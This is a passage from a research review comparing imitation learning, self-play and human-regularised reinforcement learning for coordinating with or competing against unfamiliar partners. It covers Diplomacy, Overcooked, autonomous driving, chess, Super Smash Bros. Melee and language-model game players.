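The RL agent that started from human play did far better. Its value network kept learning during self-play, but its candidate moves always came from the original human-trained policy, which limited how far it could drift from human play. It still did badly among DORAs, so it had become strong within one set of conventions but no more adaptable to others.

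### A penalty for leaving human play

Starting from a clone doesn't by itself keep RL close to human play. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, found that agents without a restraint moved away from human play as training went on, even if they had started there. They used a penalty instead, as AlphaStar did, though AlphaStar's mainly helped it explore. With $\tau$ for the cloned policy, player $i$ tries to maximise

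$$u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\tau) = \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

where $u_i$ is the expected score and $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the other players' policies. The second term is zero if the player copies the clone exactly, and large if it often chooses moves that people avoid. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $Q(a)$ is the average score that move $a$ would earn, the best compromise is to choose moves in proportion to

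$$\tau(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

For example, suppose that move A would earn 20% of the points and move B 25%. This is how often the policy would choose B:

| $\lambda$ | If people choose B 10% of the time | If people choose B once in a million times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15% | 0.0002% |
| 0.01 | 94% | 0.015% |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 100% |

With a weight of 0.01 on staying close to the clone, the policy picks the better of two moves that people play, but almost never makes one they wouldn't expect. At 0.0001, the clone has almost no effect on the policy.

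Planning with this penalty is called piKL. Bakhtin and colleagues' version, DiL-piKL, assumes that $\lambda$ varies between players, with some sticking closely to human habits and others mostly playing for points, and predicts play from that mixture. After the first turn, the agent itself plays with $\lambda = 0.0001$, so it can expect fairly human behaviour from the others without copying human mistakes. The agents that learned by self-play with this planner are called Diplodocus. Diplodocus-High trained with a stronger pull towards human play than Diplodocus-Low.

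Bakhtin and colleagues then held a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an AI was playing but not which player it was. Each agent played 50 games.

| Agent | Average score (± one standard error) | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
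| DORA | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

BRBot learned by RL against six copies of the human clone, so it is roughly a best response to the clone. The error margins are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than BRBot or the best human players. The gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is nearly three standard errors, which is harder to attribute to chance.

DORA's 13% is close to the average for seven equal players, so it could still compete with people despite its foreign conventions. No plain clone played in the tournament. In a separate test among a mixture of programs, a clone from an earlier project scored 6%, DORA 13% and the two Diplodocus agents 28% to 29%. The clone's older network probably explains part of its low score, but these results do not suggest that pure imitation would have beaten DORA.

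Bakhtin and colleagues also describe an earlier Diplomacy project in which adding RL to an imitation agent made it stronger among self-play agents but weaker among agents that imitate humans.

### Cooking with a stranger

Overcooked is a fully cooperative game. Two players share a small kitchen, where they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Both get the same reward for each soup.

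Carroll and colleagues recorded roughly 16 games between people in each of five kitchens. They split the games in half and cloned a policy from each half, making one clone available for training and using the other as a stand-in for a human partner in the tests. Self-play agents scored very highly with copies of themselves, but with the stand-in they struggled to match even a plain clone. An RL agent trained with the first clone as its partner did better with the stand-in than either the self-play agents or the plain clone.

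This is one of the few direct comparisons in which a clone did better with an unfamiliar partner than an RL policy did. But the test favoured the clone, because its partner had learned by the same method from the same group of people. Sixty people also played with the self-play agents and the RL agent trained with a clone, but not with the plain clone. The RL agent trained with a clone again did significantly better than the self-play agents, though by less than in simulation.

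The self-play agents had rigid habits. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only one, and stood waiting beside it while the human filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they relied on everyone walking round in the same direction and kept colliding with people who didn't, until those people gave way. People can learn to work around such habits, which may be why the gap was smaller with people than in simulation.

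Carroll and colleagues considered another reason why training with a clone helps. A clone behaves more randomly than a self-play partner, so the agent also practises in more varied positions. They thought this was unlikely to be the full explanation, but if variety is what matters, RL might not need human data.

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) showed in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* that reinforcement learning can produce agents that cooperate with people without training on human data. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), first trains 32 self-play agents from different random seeds and saves each one at the start, middle and end of training. A new agent then learns to work with all 96 saved partners. Partners from different seeds have different conventions, and partners from different stages have different levels of skill.

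In a study with 114 people, FCP agents delivered more soups with human partners than agents trained by self-play or with a human clone. People also preferred FCP agents as partners. As in Carroll and colleagues' study, the agent trained with a clone delivered more soups than the self-play agent, but not significantly more than agents that had trained together as a population.

Most of FCP's benefit seems to come from the range of skill. This is the average number of deliveries with different test partners:

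| Test partner | FCP | FCP with only fully trained partners |
|---|---|---|
| Clone of human players | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Both versions used 32 seeds. When Strouse and colleagues kept the partners' early training stages but used only four seeds, FCP still averaged 8.4 deliveries with the human clone, compared with 4.7 for the version trained with 32 expert partners. An agent trained only with experts seems badly prepared for a partner who hesitates or makes mistakes.

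The rival agent trained with a single cloned partner, which learned from half of five recorded games per kitchen. Larger and more varied records might have produced a much better training partner, so the study doesn't show that human data are useless. The study also didn't test a plain clone with people.

FCP's training partners also all have the same objective. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen that offers both onions and tomatoes, with a human who wants to make only tomato soup. The FCP agent spoiled the soup by adding onions. Its training partners had differed in skill and habits, but none had a preference for tomato soup.

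People don't all follow the same convention. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) found several among 25 users playing in Overcooked's ring-shaped kitchen. The paper's agent, which was trained on deliberately different conventions, was the only agent tested that scored higher with users than an expert human partner did.

### New partners in 2025 and 2026

Most recent work has continued to broaden the training. *Towards Zero-Shot Coordination between Teams of Agents* (Abderezaei, Lin and colleagues, 2025) extended Overcooked to three and five players, where an agent must work with familiar teammates and strangers at once. Its training method handled this better than self-play. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) trained an agent with a variety of deliberately imperfect partners. The agent worked well with people and collided with them less often.

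*PopGen* (2026) shows that an agent can fail badly when its partner divides the work in an unexpected way. Some of its test partners plate and serve soup but never fetch onions. In 50 games with each of them, the self-play agent never put an onion in a pot, so there was nothing to serve. Another partner fills the pot but never starts the cooking. With that partner, the self-play agent picked up dishes about 22 times a game while waiting for soup that was never cooked. PopPlay, an agent trained with a more varied population, loaded about five onions a game with the partners that only serve, but managed less than one soup a game with the partner that never starts the cooking.

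FCP did poorly here too. With a partner that fills the pot and starts it, the FCP agent served about three soups a game, the self-play agent five or six, and the PopPlay agent eight. A training population whose members differ in skill and random seed can therefore still leave out whole ways of sharing the work.

Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that an agent trained in many different kitchens might have to learn more general ways of coordinating. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies both the kitchens and the partners during training. The resulting agent did better than earlier methods when paired with other programs, clones of human players and people.

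An agent can also try to work out its partner's strategy during the game. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) tests this in games of 2,400 steps. Most earlier Overcooked studies used 400 or 600, which gave agents little time to adapt.

### Driving among other people's conventions

Nothing in a plain reward for reaching a destination favours one side of the road, as Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, point out. Cars that train with copies of themselves may also learn to pass much closer than people find comfortable. Cornelisse and Vinitsky cloned 30 minutes of human driving, then trained a policy by self-play with the loss

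$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\mathrm{RL}} + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau\,\|\,\pi)$$

The two policies have swapped places in the penalty compared with Diplodocus, so it mainly punishes neglecting actions that people often take.

Each policy was tested in 10,000 new traffic scenes, first with copies of itself driving every car and then with the other cars replaying recorded human driving.

| Policy | Reaches goal among copies | Reaches goal among recordings | Drop | Collides among copies | Collides among recordings |
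|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 49% | 44% | 5 points | 14% | 14% |
| Self-play | 86% | 67% | 18 points | 9% | 27% |
| Self-play with penalty | 87% | 76% | 10 points | 6% | 15% |

Among recorded human drivers, the self-play policy reached its goal more often than the clone, but its performance dropped more than three times as much as the clone's, and it collided about twice as often. The clone's lower collision rate is partly misleading because the clone drove off the road in 19% of scenes, which removed it before it could collide. The recorded cars also can't brake or swerve, so some collisions are weak evidence of whether the policy could coordinate with real drivers.

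A year later, *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reported the opposite result. Its system, Gigaflow, trained a policy on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving with no human data. The policy set new records on three driving benchmarks without training on any of them. On one benchmark it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and the researchers judged that only five were both avoidable and the policy's fault.

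Gigaflow differs in more than scale. It rewards cars for keeping to their lanes and penalises them for running red lights and stop signs, so its rewards already include many human conventions. It also gives each car a random mix of priorities that the others can't see. Some cars drive cautiously, some run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. The policy therefore trains with a range of unfamiliar drivers, much as an FCP policy trains with a range of partners.

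Rules, rather than human drivers, controlled the surrounding cars in all of Gigaflow's three benchmarks, although two took their scenes from recordings of real traffic. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) built on Gigaflow's ideas but didn't match its results, partly because its policies relied too much on other vehicles to cooperate.

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, compared a self-play policy and a clone in several kinds of traffic. The clone, SMART, had learned from a large set of recordings of human driving. Scores run from 0 to 100 and reward smooth driving in lane as well as reaching the goal safely. These are for 1,000 scenes chosen for their difficulty:

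| Surrounding traffic | Self-play policy | Clone |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of itself | 59 | 37 |
| Recordings of human drivers | 37 | 38 |
| Rule-based drivers | 45 | 28 |
| Cautious drivers trained by self-play | 40 | 10 |

The clone matched the self-play policy only among human recordings, which came from the same collection as its demonstrations. The rule-based drivers are a fairer test of generalisation because neither policy had trained with them. Both policies scored about a quarter lower among these drivers than among copies of themselves, though the self-play policy lost more points. In a second set of 1,000 randomly chosen scenes, the self-play policy's score fell from 65 among copies to 58 among the rule-based drivers, while the clone's rose from 47 to 48. The clone was the weaker driver, but this comparison doesn't show that it generalised worse.

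The results with the cautious drivers suggest otherwise, as the clone lost nearly three quarters of its score among them. However, these drivers had learned by self-play, which may have made them more familiar to the self-play policy. The study's rule-based planners also did very badly among them.

A small amount of human data still seems useful after very long training. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained policies on about 60 years of simulated driving. Among recorded human drivers, a policy trained by self-play alone caused collisions in 2.1% of scenes. Adding a penalty based on 30 minutes of human driving cut this to 0.7%. SMART, which was trained on 52 days of human driving, caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes. With or without the penalty, the self-play policy completed its journey without any accident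 about 97% of the time.

*SPACeR* (2025) also combines self-play with human data, but uses a large imitation model to reward human-like driving.

### Which of these results are about opponents

In Overcooked, the other player is purely a partner. An agent that collides with people in the kitchen has failed to coordinate, which is little evidence about whether an opponent could beat it. Driving is also mostly a coordination problem, because drivers have their own destinations but nobody gains from a crash. Seven-player Diplomacy mixes cooperation and competition, since the same players are rivals on one turn and useful allies on the next. DORA's poor results there could come from weak play against attackers, failure to find allies, or both.

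*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* also tests its method in a purely adversarial game. It trains a DORA agent for France against Austria, a two-player variant with the same rules. The agent's unfamiliar conventions no longer mattered there, because neither player had anyone to ally with. Top human players could practise against the agent for as long as they liked before the official games. DORA had never seen a human game, but it averaged 78% of the points over 26 games after a correction for luck.

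It still had weaknesses that these players didn't find. An attacker built from DORA's own networks won about 90% of its games against it.

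## Imitators trained on very large collections of games

If a cloned policy learns from enough different players, most of what a new opponent does may resemble something in the records. Chess is a good place to test this best case for imitation, because the website Lichess publishes billions of its players' games. Networks trained on positions from these games play well in positions they have never seen. But the strongest of them learned from a chess engine's evaluations, not from people's moves, and an engine can evaluate any position, including those that nobody has reached in a recorded game.

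### Learning chess from an engine

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took about 530 million different positions from 10 million Lichess games and labelled them with Stockfish, the strongest chess engine. Stockfish spent 0.05 seconds on each legal move to estimate the chance of winning after it, producing 15.3 billion estimates. The researchers then trained networks to choose moves without searching ahead, using three different training targets.

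One network learned to copy Stockfish's best move, which is behaviour cloning with an engine as the demonstrator. Another learned to predict the value of a position, and chose the move that left its opponent worst off. The third learned to predict the value of each move and chose the highest. These results are for small networks trained on a million games, with Elo ratings relative to the clone:

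| Training target | Agrees with Stockfish's best move | Puzzles solved | Elo, same games | Elo, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best move | 56.7% | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |
| Value of the position | 58.5% | 77.5% | 257 | 264 |
| Value of each move | 63.0% | 83.3% | 492 | 252 |

Each position provides about 30 move values but only one best move. With equal numbers of examples, the two networks trained on values were about equally strong, and both were still roughly 250 Elo points ahead of the cloning network, enough to score about 81% against it. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that the best move carries less information. For example, it doesn't show whether the second-best move is nearly as good or loses at once. They expect that copying the engine's preferences over all the moves would close most of the gap. None of the three networks learned by playing, so cloning's disadvantage here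 came from its labels.

The largest network, with 270 million parameters, learned move values. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, although only 1.33% of the starting positions were in its training data. In a test set of ordinary games from the following month, 14.7% of positions were in the training data, mostly from the first few moves. Memorising positions therefore can't explain how well the network plays. But the ordinary games came from players on the same website, so most of the new positions were of a familiar kind.

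The range of positions a model learns from also depends on how training samples the game records. Ruoss and colleagues removed repeated positions, so a common opening position counted no more than one that arose once. When they kept the repeats and trained a small network on positions as often as they occur in real games, it solved 50% of puzzles, down from 83%. A clone trained directly on game records may therefore spend much of its training on the same few openings.

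### 2,895 against people, 2,299 against programs

The 270-million-parameter network reached a Lichess rating of 2,895 in games against people, which is grandmaster level. In games almost entirely against other programs, its rating was only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible explanations:

- People tend to resign lost positions, while programs play on. The network sometimes wanders when it is winning, because it gives several moves the top value and doesn't remember its earlier plan. The researchers reduced this problem by letting Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves when all of them looked almost certain to win.
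- Most people on Lichess rarely play programs, so ratings in the two groups may not be comparable.
- The network makes occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may punish more severely.

Only the last explanation concerns how the network copes with different opponents, and some evidence supports it. Strong chess players who studied the games found that a single tactical blunder caused most of the losses to programs. They also described the network's style as aggressive, with sacrifices that are difficult for people to answer but work less well against engines that calculate accurately.

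The 596-point gap alone doesn't show how much each explanation contributes. To find out, Ruoss and colleagues would have needed to rate another program against both people and programs. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learns from self-play, would be a good candidate. Its move-choosing network is rated 2,224 against Lichess programs when it plays without search. If it also reached about 2,900 against people, the gap would have little to do with imitation. But the only program Ruoss and colleagues tested in games exclusively against people was their own network.

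Their other ratings allow a small comparison between supervised learning and self-play. They ran a tournament among 11 programs, and also tested some of them against the programs on Lichess. None of these three networks searches ahead:

| Network | Learned from | Tournament rating | Rating against Lichess programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270-million-parameter network | Stockfish's judgements | 2,299 | 2,299 |
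| Leela, choosing by move probabilities | Self-play | 2,292 | 2,224 |
| Leela, choosing by predicted value | Self-play | 2,418 | 2,318 |

The researchers set the tournament scale so that their own network, trained on Stockfish, has the same rating in the tournament as against programs on Lichess. On this scale, the two self-play networks rated 68 and 100 points lower against the Lichess programs than in the tournament. They played only 37 and 46 games on Lichess, so this could easily be chance. Still, there is no sign that the Stockfish-trained network did worse against outside programs.

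### Labels for positions that nobody played

An engine can also fill gaps in the records by acting as the expert in DAgger, for example in games against an opponent who always plays opening B. Ruoss and colleagues didn't add positions this way, but their move values cover bad moves that no recorded player chose, because Stockfish assessed every legal move. The labelling would have taken about 8,864 days without parallel computing, but it needed no human expert.

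Records of human games don't have this advantage, and even a far larger collection has produced a weaker player. Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, filtered nearly 8 billion Lichess games down to 1.07 billion between players rated at least 1,800, more than 100 times as many games as Ruoss and colleagues used. A clone with 210 million parameters reached a rating of 1,837 against a version of Stockfish limited to 2,000. It beat every other public network Badanin tested that had also learned without rewards, preference tuning or search, including one 13 times its size. Further training on 26 million games by players rated at least 2,200 raised its rating to 1,890. Training on broad records first and the best players' games afterwards also worked in StarCraft II. Even so, Badanin describes the clone as far weaker than systems such as the network trained on Stockfish's move values.

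### How a clone can outplay the people it copied

A clone of human players can still be stronger than any of them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, explain this as a kind of voting. A clone trained on many players learns their average move probabilities. A setting called the sampling temperature, $\tau$, then determines how strongly it favours the most common moves. If the clone gives move $a$ a probability $p(a)$, it plays that move with probability

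$$p_\tau(a) = \frac{p(a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b p(b)^{1/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the clone plays each move as often as the recorded players did. Zhang and colleagues prove that the clone can't outperform the best of those players at this temperature if they all contributed equally to the records of every position. As the temperature approaches zero, the clone always plays the most popular move.

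Suppose that 40% of players find the best move in each of two positions. In the first position, the others are evenly split among four different mistakes. In the second, they all fall for the same trap. This is how often the clone finds the best move:

| Temperature | Four different mistakes | One shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 31% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

The low-temperature clone in effect takes a vote among the recorded players, which removes individual players' mistakes but means it always repeats a mistake that most of them make. An opponent who sets the trap in the second position would beat the clone every time, while an ordinary player from the records would escape 40% of the time.

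Zhang and colleagues trained networks on Lichess games by players rated up to 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two networks reached ratings of about 1,500, well above any player in their training games. They earned these ratings against three levels of Stockfish, which plays nothing like a 1,000-rated person, so the improvement wasn't limited to opponents like those in the training games. The improvement came mostly from a few important positions. For the network trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions.

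The network trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not outperform them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety in the recorded moves. In common positions, these varied most in the 1,000 group and least in the 1,500 group, so voting had fewer individual mistakes to remove in the latter. This fits their theory, but the groups also differed in skill. A better test would change the variety of the records while keeping the players' skill the same.

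The theory also assumes that the games the clone plays resemble those in the records. If an opponent creates a position unlike any that the recorded players faced, there are no recorded moves to count as votes. Zhang and colleagues say that a network's ability to remove errors is not evidence that it can find solutions beyond those of a human expert.

### Judged by likeness to people

The Maia chess networks aim instead to play like people, mistakes included. The usual test is how often a network predicts the move a person played. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced nine networks, each trained on players at one rating level from 1,100 to 1,900. Each network was most accurate at or near its own level, and its accuracy fell steadily for players further away. The lowest accuracy was 46%, when the network trained on 1,900-rated players predicted the moves of 1,100-rated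 players.

Prediction has since improved. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that Maia-3 correctly predicts 57.1% of moves, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 and 51.6% for the original networks. The test positions come from games between people and exclude the first ten moves and moves made in a hurry. A network could do very well on this test and still respond badly to an opponent who plays unlike a person.

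Monroe and colleagues also used this type of network in Leela Chess Zero, where it added more than 100 Elo points. Like AlphaGo Zero's network, it learned from the engine's self-play games to predict the moves the search favoured. Supervised learning can therefore produce a convincing imitation of a club player or part of an engine that has beaten Stockfish in tournaments, depending largely on whose games the network learns from.

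### Rearranging the pieces

Chess960 starts with the back-row pieces in a random order, so memorised openings help little. This is a bigger change than any new opponent could cause in ordinary chess. Ruoss and colleagues' smallest network was rated 1,539 in Chess960 games against Lichess programs, compared with 2,054 in ordinary chess.

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, more thoroughly tested a 270-million-parameter clone trained on the same dataset to copy Stockfish's best moves. They removed from the training data the few positions that can arise only through pawn promotion, such as those with three white queens, and then tested the clone on such positions.

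| Test positions | Legal moves | Agrees with Stockfish's best move |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary games | 100% | 56% |
| Games with extra pieces | 97% | 30% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 71% |
| Puzzles with unfamiliar sets of pieces | 99.6% | 68% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96% | 23% |
| Artificial boards with up to 15 knights | 90% | 2% |

The clone could apply the rules almost anywhere, but the quality of its moves varied much more. It did nearly as well on the unfamiliar puzzles as on ordinary ones, perhaps because a puzzle usually has one clearly best move. Agreement is a harsh measure for starting positions because many moves there are reasonable.

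Mészáros and colleagues also had the clone play full games against five weakened levels of Stockfish. It finished above three of them in ordinary chess but only one in Chess960, where its rating relative to each level was 224 to 253 points lower. On Lichess, where it played both people and programs, its ratings in the two games were similar, at 1,550 and 1,571. It was better than 48.5% of players in ordinary chess and 42.9% in Chess960.

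The researchers suggest that Stockfish searches just as well from any starting position, whereas people also lose the benefit of openings and patterns they know. If so, the same policy can seem brittle or robust depending on how well its opponents cope with the change. Neither study gave a self-play network the same test, so it is unclear whether its performance would have dropped less.

### Fighting-game clones before and after RL

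*Super Smash Bros. Melee* is a fighting game with 26 characters, and players have recorded hundreds of thousands of online matches. Hamelink (2025), in *Transfer Learning on Character Matchups in Super Smash Bros. Melee*, trained four clones on equal numbers of human replays that differed in which characters appeared. Each clone then played 100 matches as the character Fox against the game's strongest built-in computer player, which also played Fox and does not appear in the replays.

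| Character copied | Character faced in the replays | Matches won | After extra training on Fox against Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox | Fox | 81% | 84% |
| Fox | Others | 7% | 6% |
| Others | Fox | 0% | 3% |
| Others | Others | 0% | 29% |

The first clone could beat an opponent that no recorded player had faced. The second also copied Fox players and predicted moves in Fox-against-Fox matches almost as well as the first, but it won only 7% of its matches. Hamelink found no convincing explanation. The recorded opponents might matter enormously even when they barely affect prediction test results, but then extra training on the right kind of match should have helped, and it didn't. The second clone may therefore have had some other problem.

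In *Faynt*, a much larger project, Janati, Kuzmin and colleagues (2026) also found that prediction accuracy can be a misleading measure of playing strength. They trained clones with 10 million and 75 million parameters on about 840,000 human replays. After further supervised training that favoured wins by top players, the small clone won 70% of its games against a panel of other programs. The large clone won only 45% before that extra training, although it predicted human moves slightly better.

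Janati and colleagues then trained both clones by RL and tested them against a version of Slippi-AI, another *Melee* program, that neither had faced in training. All the programs in this test could act without added delay.

| Network | Wins before RL | Wins after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million parameters | 23 of 68 | 68 of 68 |
| 75 million parameters | 25 of 68 | 58 of 68 |

This is strong evidence that RL can improve a large-scale clone's results against a held-out opponent. However, the researchers used other versions of Slippi-AI to choose which small network to keep, so the opponent was not entirely unrelated to that choice. They also didn't compare the networks' results against people, whose play the clones had learned from, so the test doesn't show whether RL reduced the drop in results from familiar to new opponents.

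What the networks learned also carried over to other characters, even though all the RL training games were Fox against Fox. Against a twelve-character version of Slippi-AI, the small network improved from 8 wins in 24 games to 24 in 24. Fox appeared in only two games of each test. The second test used more stages, and this version of Slippi-AI had a reaction delay of about a third of a second in both tests.

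RL did not work this well at first. After 45 hours of training, the small network lost all 34 games against Slippi-AI's "Grandmaster" version. Janati and colleagues then greatly reduced the penalty for departing from the clone, stopped using the built-in computer player as a training opponent, and changed several other settings. The network improved within hours. They made these changes together, so it isn't clear whether staying too close to human play had been the problem.

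## Language-model players trained on game records or by playing

A language model can learn a game by copying transcripts or by playing and learning from the results. In one direct comparison, the model that learned by playing won more often against an opponent that was new to both. But in a bargaining experiment, a model got better terms from unfamiliar opponents after imitation training, and subsequent RL training undid the improvement. The popular claim that imitation memorises while RL generalises comes from tasks where the rules changed and there was no opponent.

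### How a language model learns a game

A program gives the language model the rules and a description of the position in words. The model writes some reasoning and then a move in a fixed format. The program extracts the move, updates the game and describes the new position to the other player.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on transcripts of other players' games. This is behaviour cloning, except that the model may copy the demonstrators' written reasoning as well as their moves. In RL, the model writes its own reasoning, and training makes a response more likely if the game then goes better than usual.

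Both methods start from a model pretrained on text about many games, so "absent from the demonstrations" means only absent from the fine-tuning data. Even if the fine-tuning transcripts never include the four-move checkmate, the pretraining text probably explains how to stop it.

A language model trained on text about a strategy may not use it when playing. According to *PokerSkill* (2026), language models have learned a great deal about poker but play far worse than programs based on equilibrium calculations. Giving them expert-written advice for each situation and limiting them to reasonable actions cut their losses to a strong poker program by 49% to 61%, without further training.

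### Self-play without a game

Some methods called self-play are forms of imitation. SPIN, introduced in 2024, starts with prompts and expert responses. In each round, the previous version of the model, $\pi^k$, writes its own response $y'$ to a prompt $x$ that has the expert response $y$. Training then raises the average of

$$\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^k(y\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi^k(y'\mid x)}\right)$$

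where $\sigma$ is an increasing function and $\beta$ sets the scale. The new model $\pi$ improves on this measure by making the expert's response more likely and its predecessor's less likely. The "opponent" is the older model, but they don't play a game, and nothing in the formula depends on who would win one.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* that SPIN is a form of adversarial imitation learning. A scoring function learns to tell the expert's responses from the model's, while the model learns to produce responses that score as well as the expert's. Once the two sets of responses match, the model has nothing left to learn. A model trained with SPIN on poker transcripts would be trained to reproduce the recorded players' decisions, including their mistakes, so an experiment with SPIN belongs on the imitation side of the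 comparison.

### SPIRAL against an opponent new to both methods

By contrast, *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on the results of real games of noughts and crosses, a simple resource-trading game and Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards. One model played both sides, and the only reward was the final result. Training compared each result with the average for the same role in the same game, so the first player got no credit for the advantage of moving first. Without this correction, the model stopped writing out its reasoning after about 200 training steps.

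For comparison, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the same starting model on 25,000 winning transcripts from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, playing against itself. They tested both versions on the training games and on harder variants. The opponent was apparently Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash, since the figures match others that the paper reports for that opponent. Neither version had trained against Gemini.

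| Game | Starting model wins | SFT wins | Self-play wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses, 3×3 | 17.5% | 46.9% | 54.3% |
| Noughts and crosses, 5×5 | 5.5% | 17.8% | 27.3% |
| Kuhn poker, 3 cards | 21.5% | 43.6% | 53.9% |
| Kuhn poker, 5 cards | 21.9% | 28.6% | 50.1% |
| Trading, 5 resources | 15.6% | 26.7% | 33.2% |
| Trading, 8 resources | 5.5% | 8.7% | 31.0% |

On the three training games, the SFT model averaged a 39% win rate against a held-out opponent, and the self-play model averaged 47%. This is a fair comparison of their strength against that opponent, but the table has no results against familiar opponents, so it doesn't show which model's results dropped more when the opponent changed.

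Both models did worse on the harder variants, but this drop came from a change of game. The SFT model lost 21 percentage points on average and the self-play model lost 11. Nearly all of this difference came from poker and trading; in noughts and crosses, both models lost between 27 and 30 points.

Some of the improvement from either method may have little to do with strategy. The starting model had not been trained to follow users' requests, so it may have lost many games by misunderstanding the task or answering in the wrong format. An ordinary instruction-tuned model averaged 49% on the same three games, slightly more than the self-play model.

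Results on games absent from training support the same conclusion. In Pig Dice, where players decide when to stop rolling, the starting model won 0.2% of its games against Gemini, the instruction-tuned model won 97.6% and the self-play model won 99.8%. In the other two unseen games, the self-play model was 6 and 9 points ahead of the instruction-tuned one. Self-play probably taught the model something that carried over to new games, but much less than the comparison with the starting model suggests.

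Results in Pig Dice also depended heavily on the test opponent. A version trained only on the trading game won 98.6% of its games against Gemini, but 1.1% against versions trained only on noughts and crosses or only on poker.

Liu and colleagues also tried RL against fixed opponents. A model trained against Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite won none of its games against it early in training and 62.5% near the end, while the self-play model kept winning about half its games against a slightly older copy of itself. Liu and colleagues interpret this rise as exploitation of a fixed opponent. But a model that was improving at the game in general would also win more, and a model of any strength will usually win about half its games against a recent copy of itself.

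The stronger evidence for self-play comes from maths and science tests, where self-play on Kuhn poker raised the average score from 34.0 to 43.4. Models trained on the same game against fixed opponents scored 33.4 and 29.6. These tests measure general reasoning rather than play against new opponents. The choice of fixed opponent can also matter a lot. In *GIFT* (2026), a small model succeeded in 75% of noughts-and-crosses games after training against Qwen3-14B, but 46% after training against Gemini-2.5-Flash.

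### Bargaining with an unfamiliar model

Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, tested imitation and RL against a familiar and an unfamiliar opponent. In each trade, the buyer has a secret maximum price and the seller a secret minimum. If these are $100 and $60, a deal creates $40 of gains, and a price of $70 gives the buyer $30 of that, or three quarters.

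The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3 models on transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with itself. They then continued with RL, using GPT-4.1 as the only opponent, and tested every version against GPT-4.1 and o3-mini. Both opponents were new to the SFT model, but only o3-mini was new to the RL model. This is the average share of the gains that the 8-billion-parameter model got as a buyer when it made a deal:

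| Version | Against GPT-4.1 | Against o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.4% | 11.2% |
| After SFT | 40.8% | 36.1% |
| After SFT and RL | 20.4% | 11.6% |

Imitation clearly improved the terms that the buyer got from both unfamiliar opponents, GPT-4.1 and o3-mini. RL removed the improvement, even against GPT-4.1, which it had trained with. The RL model's share was 9 points lower against o3-mini than against GPT-4.1, but the original model's was 11 points lower. o3-mini was a tougher bargainer, so there is no sign that RL had fitted the model too closely to GPT-4.1.

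The share per deal leaves out failed negotiations. SFT made the 8-billion-parameter buyer close more deals, so its advantage remains when failures are counted. But SFT made the 14-billion-parameter seller so demanding that its deal rate against o3-mini fell from 94.5% to 41.0%. RL raised the rate to 95.5%. Multiplying the deal rate by the share per deal shows that the seller captured about 31% of all available gains with the original model and 36% after RL. The SFT seller captured at most about 28%, because its share per deal was no higher than 68% in any price range.

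The reward explains much of this pattern. It gave no credit for a share of the gains when the model walked away or accepted a deal at a loss. Closing a deal could raise the reward but never lower it, so RL taught the model to close deals. When no profitable deal was possible, the smaller seller accepted a losing deal with o3-mini 4% of the time originally, 0.25% after SFT and 6.5% after RL. A reward for winning at chess wouldn't have this flaw, so the experiment is better evidence about this reward than about RL in general.

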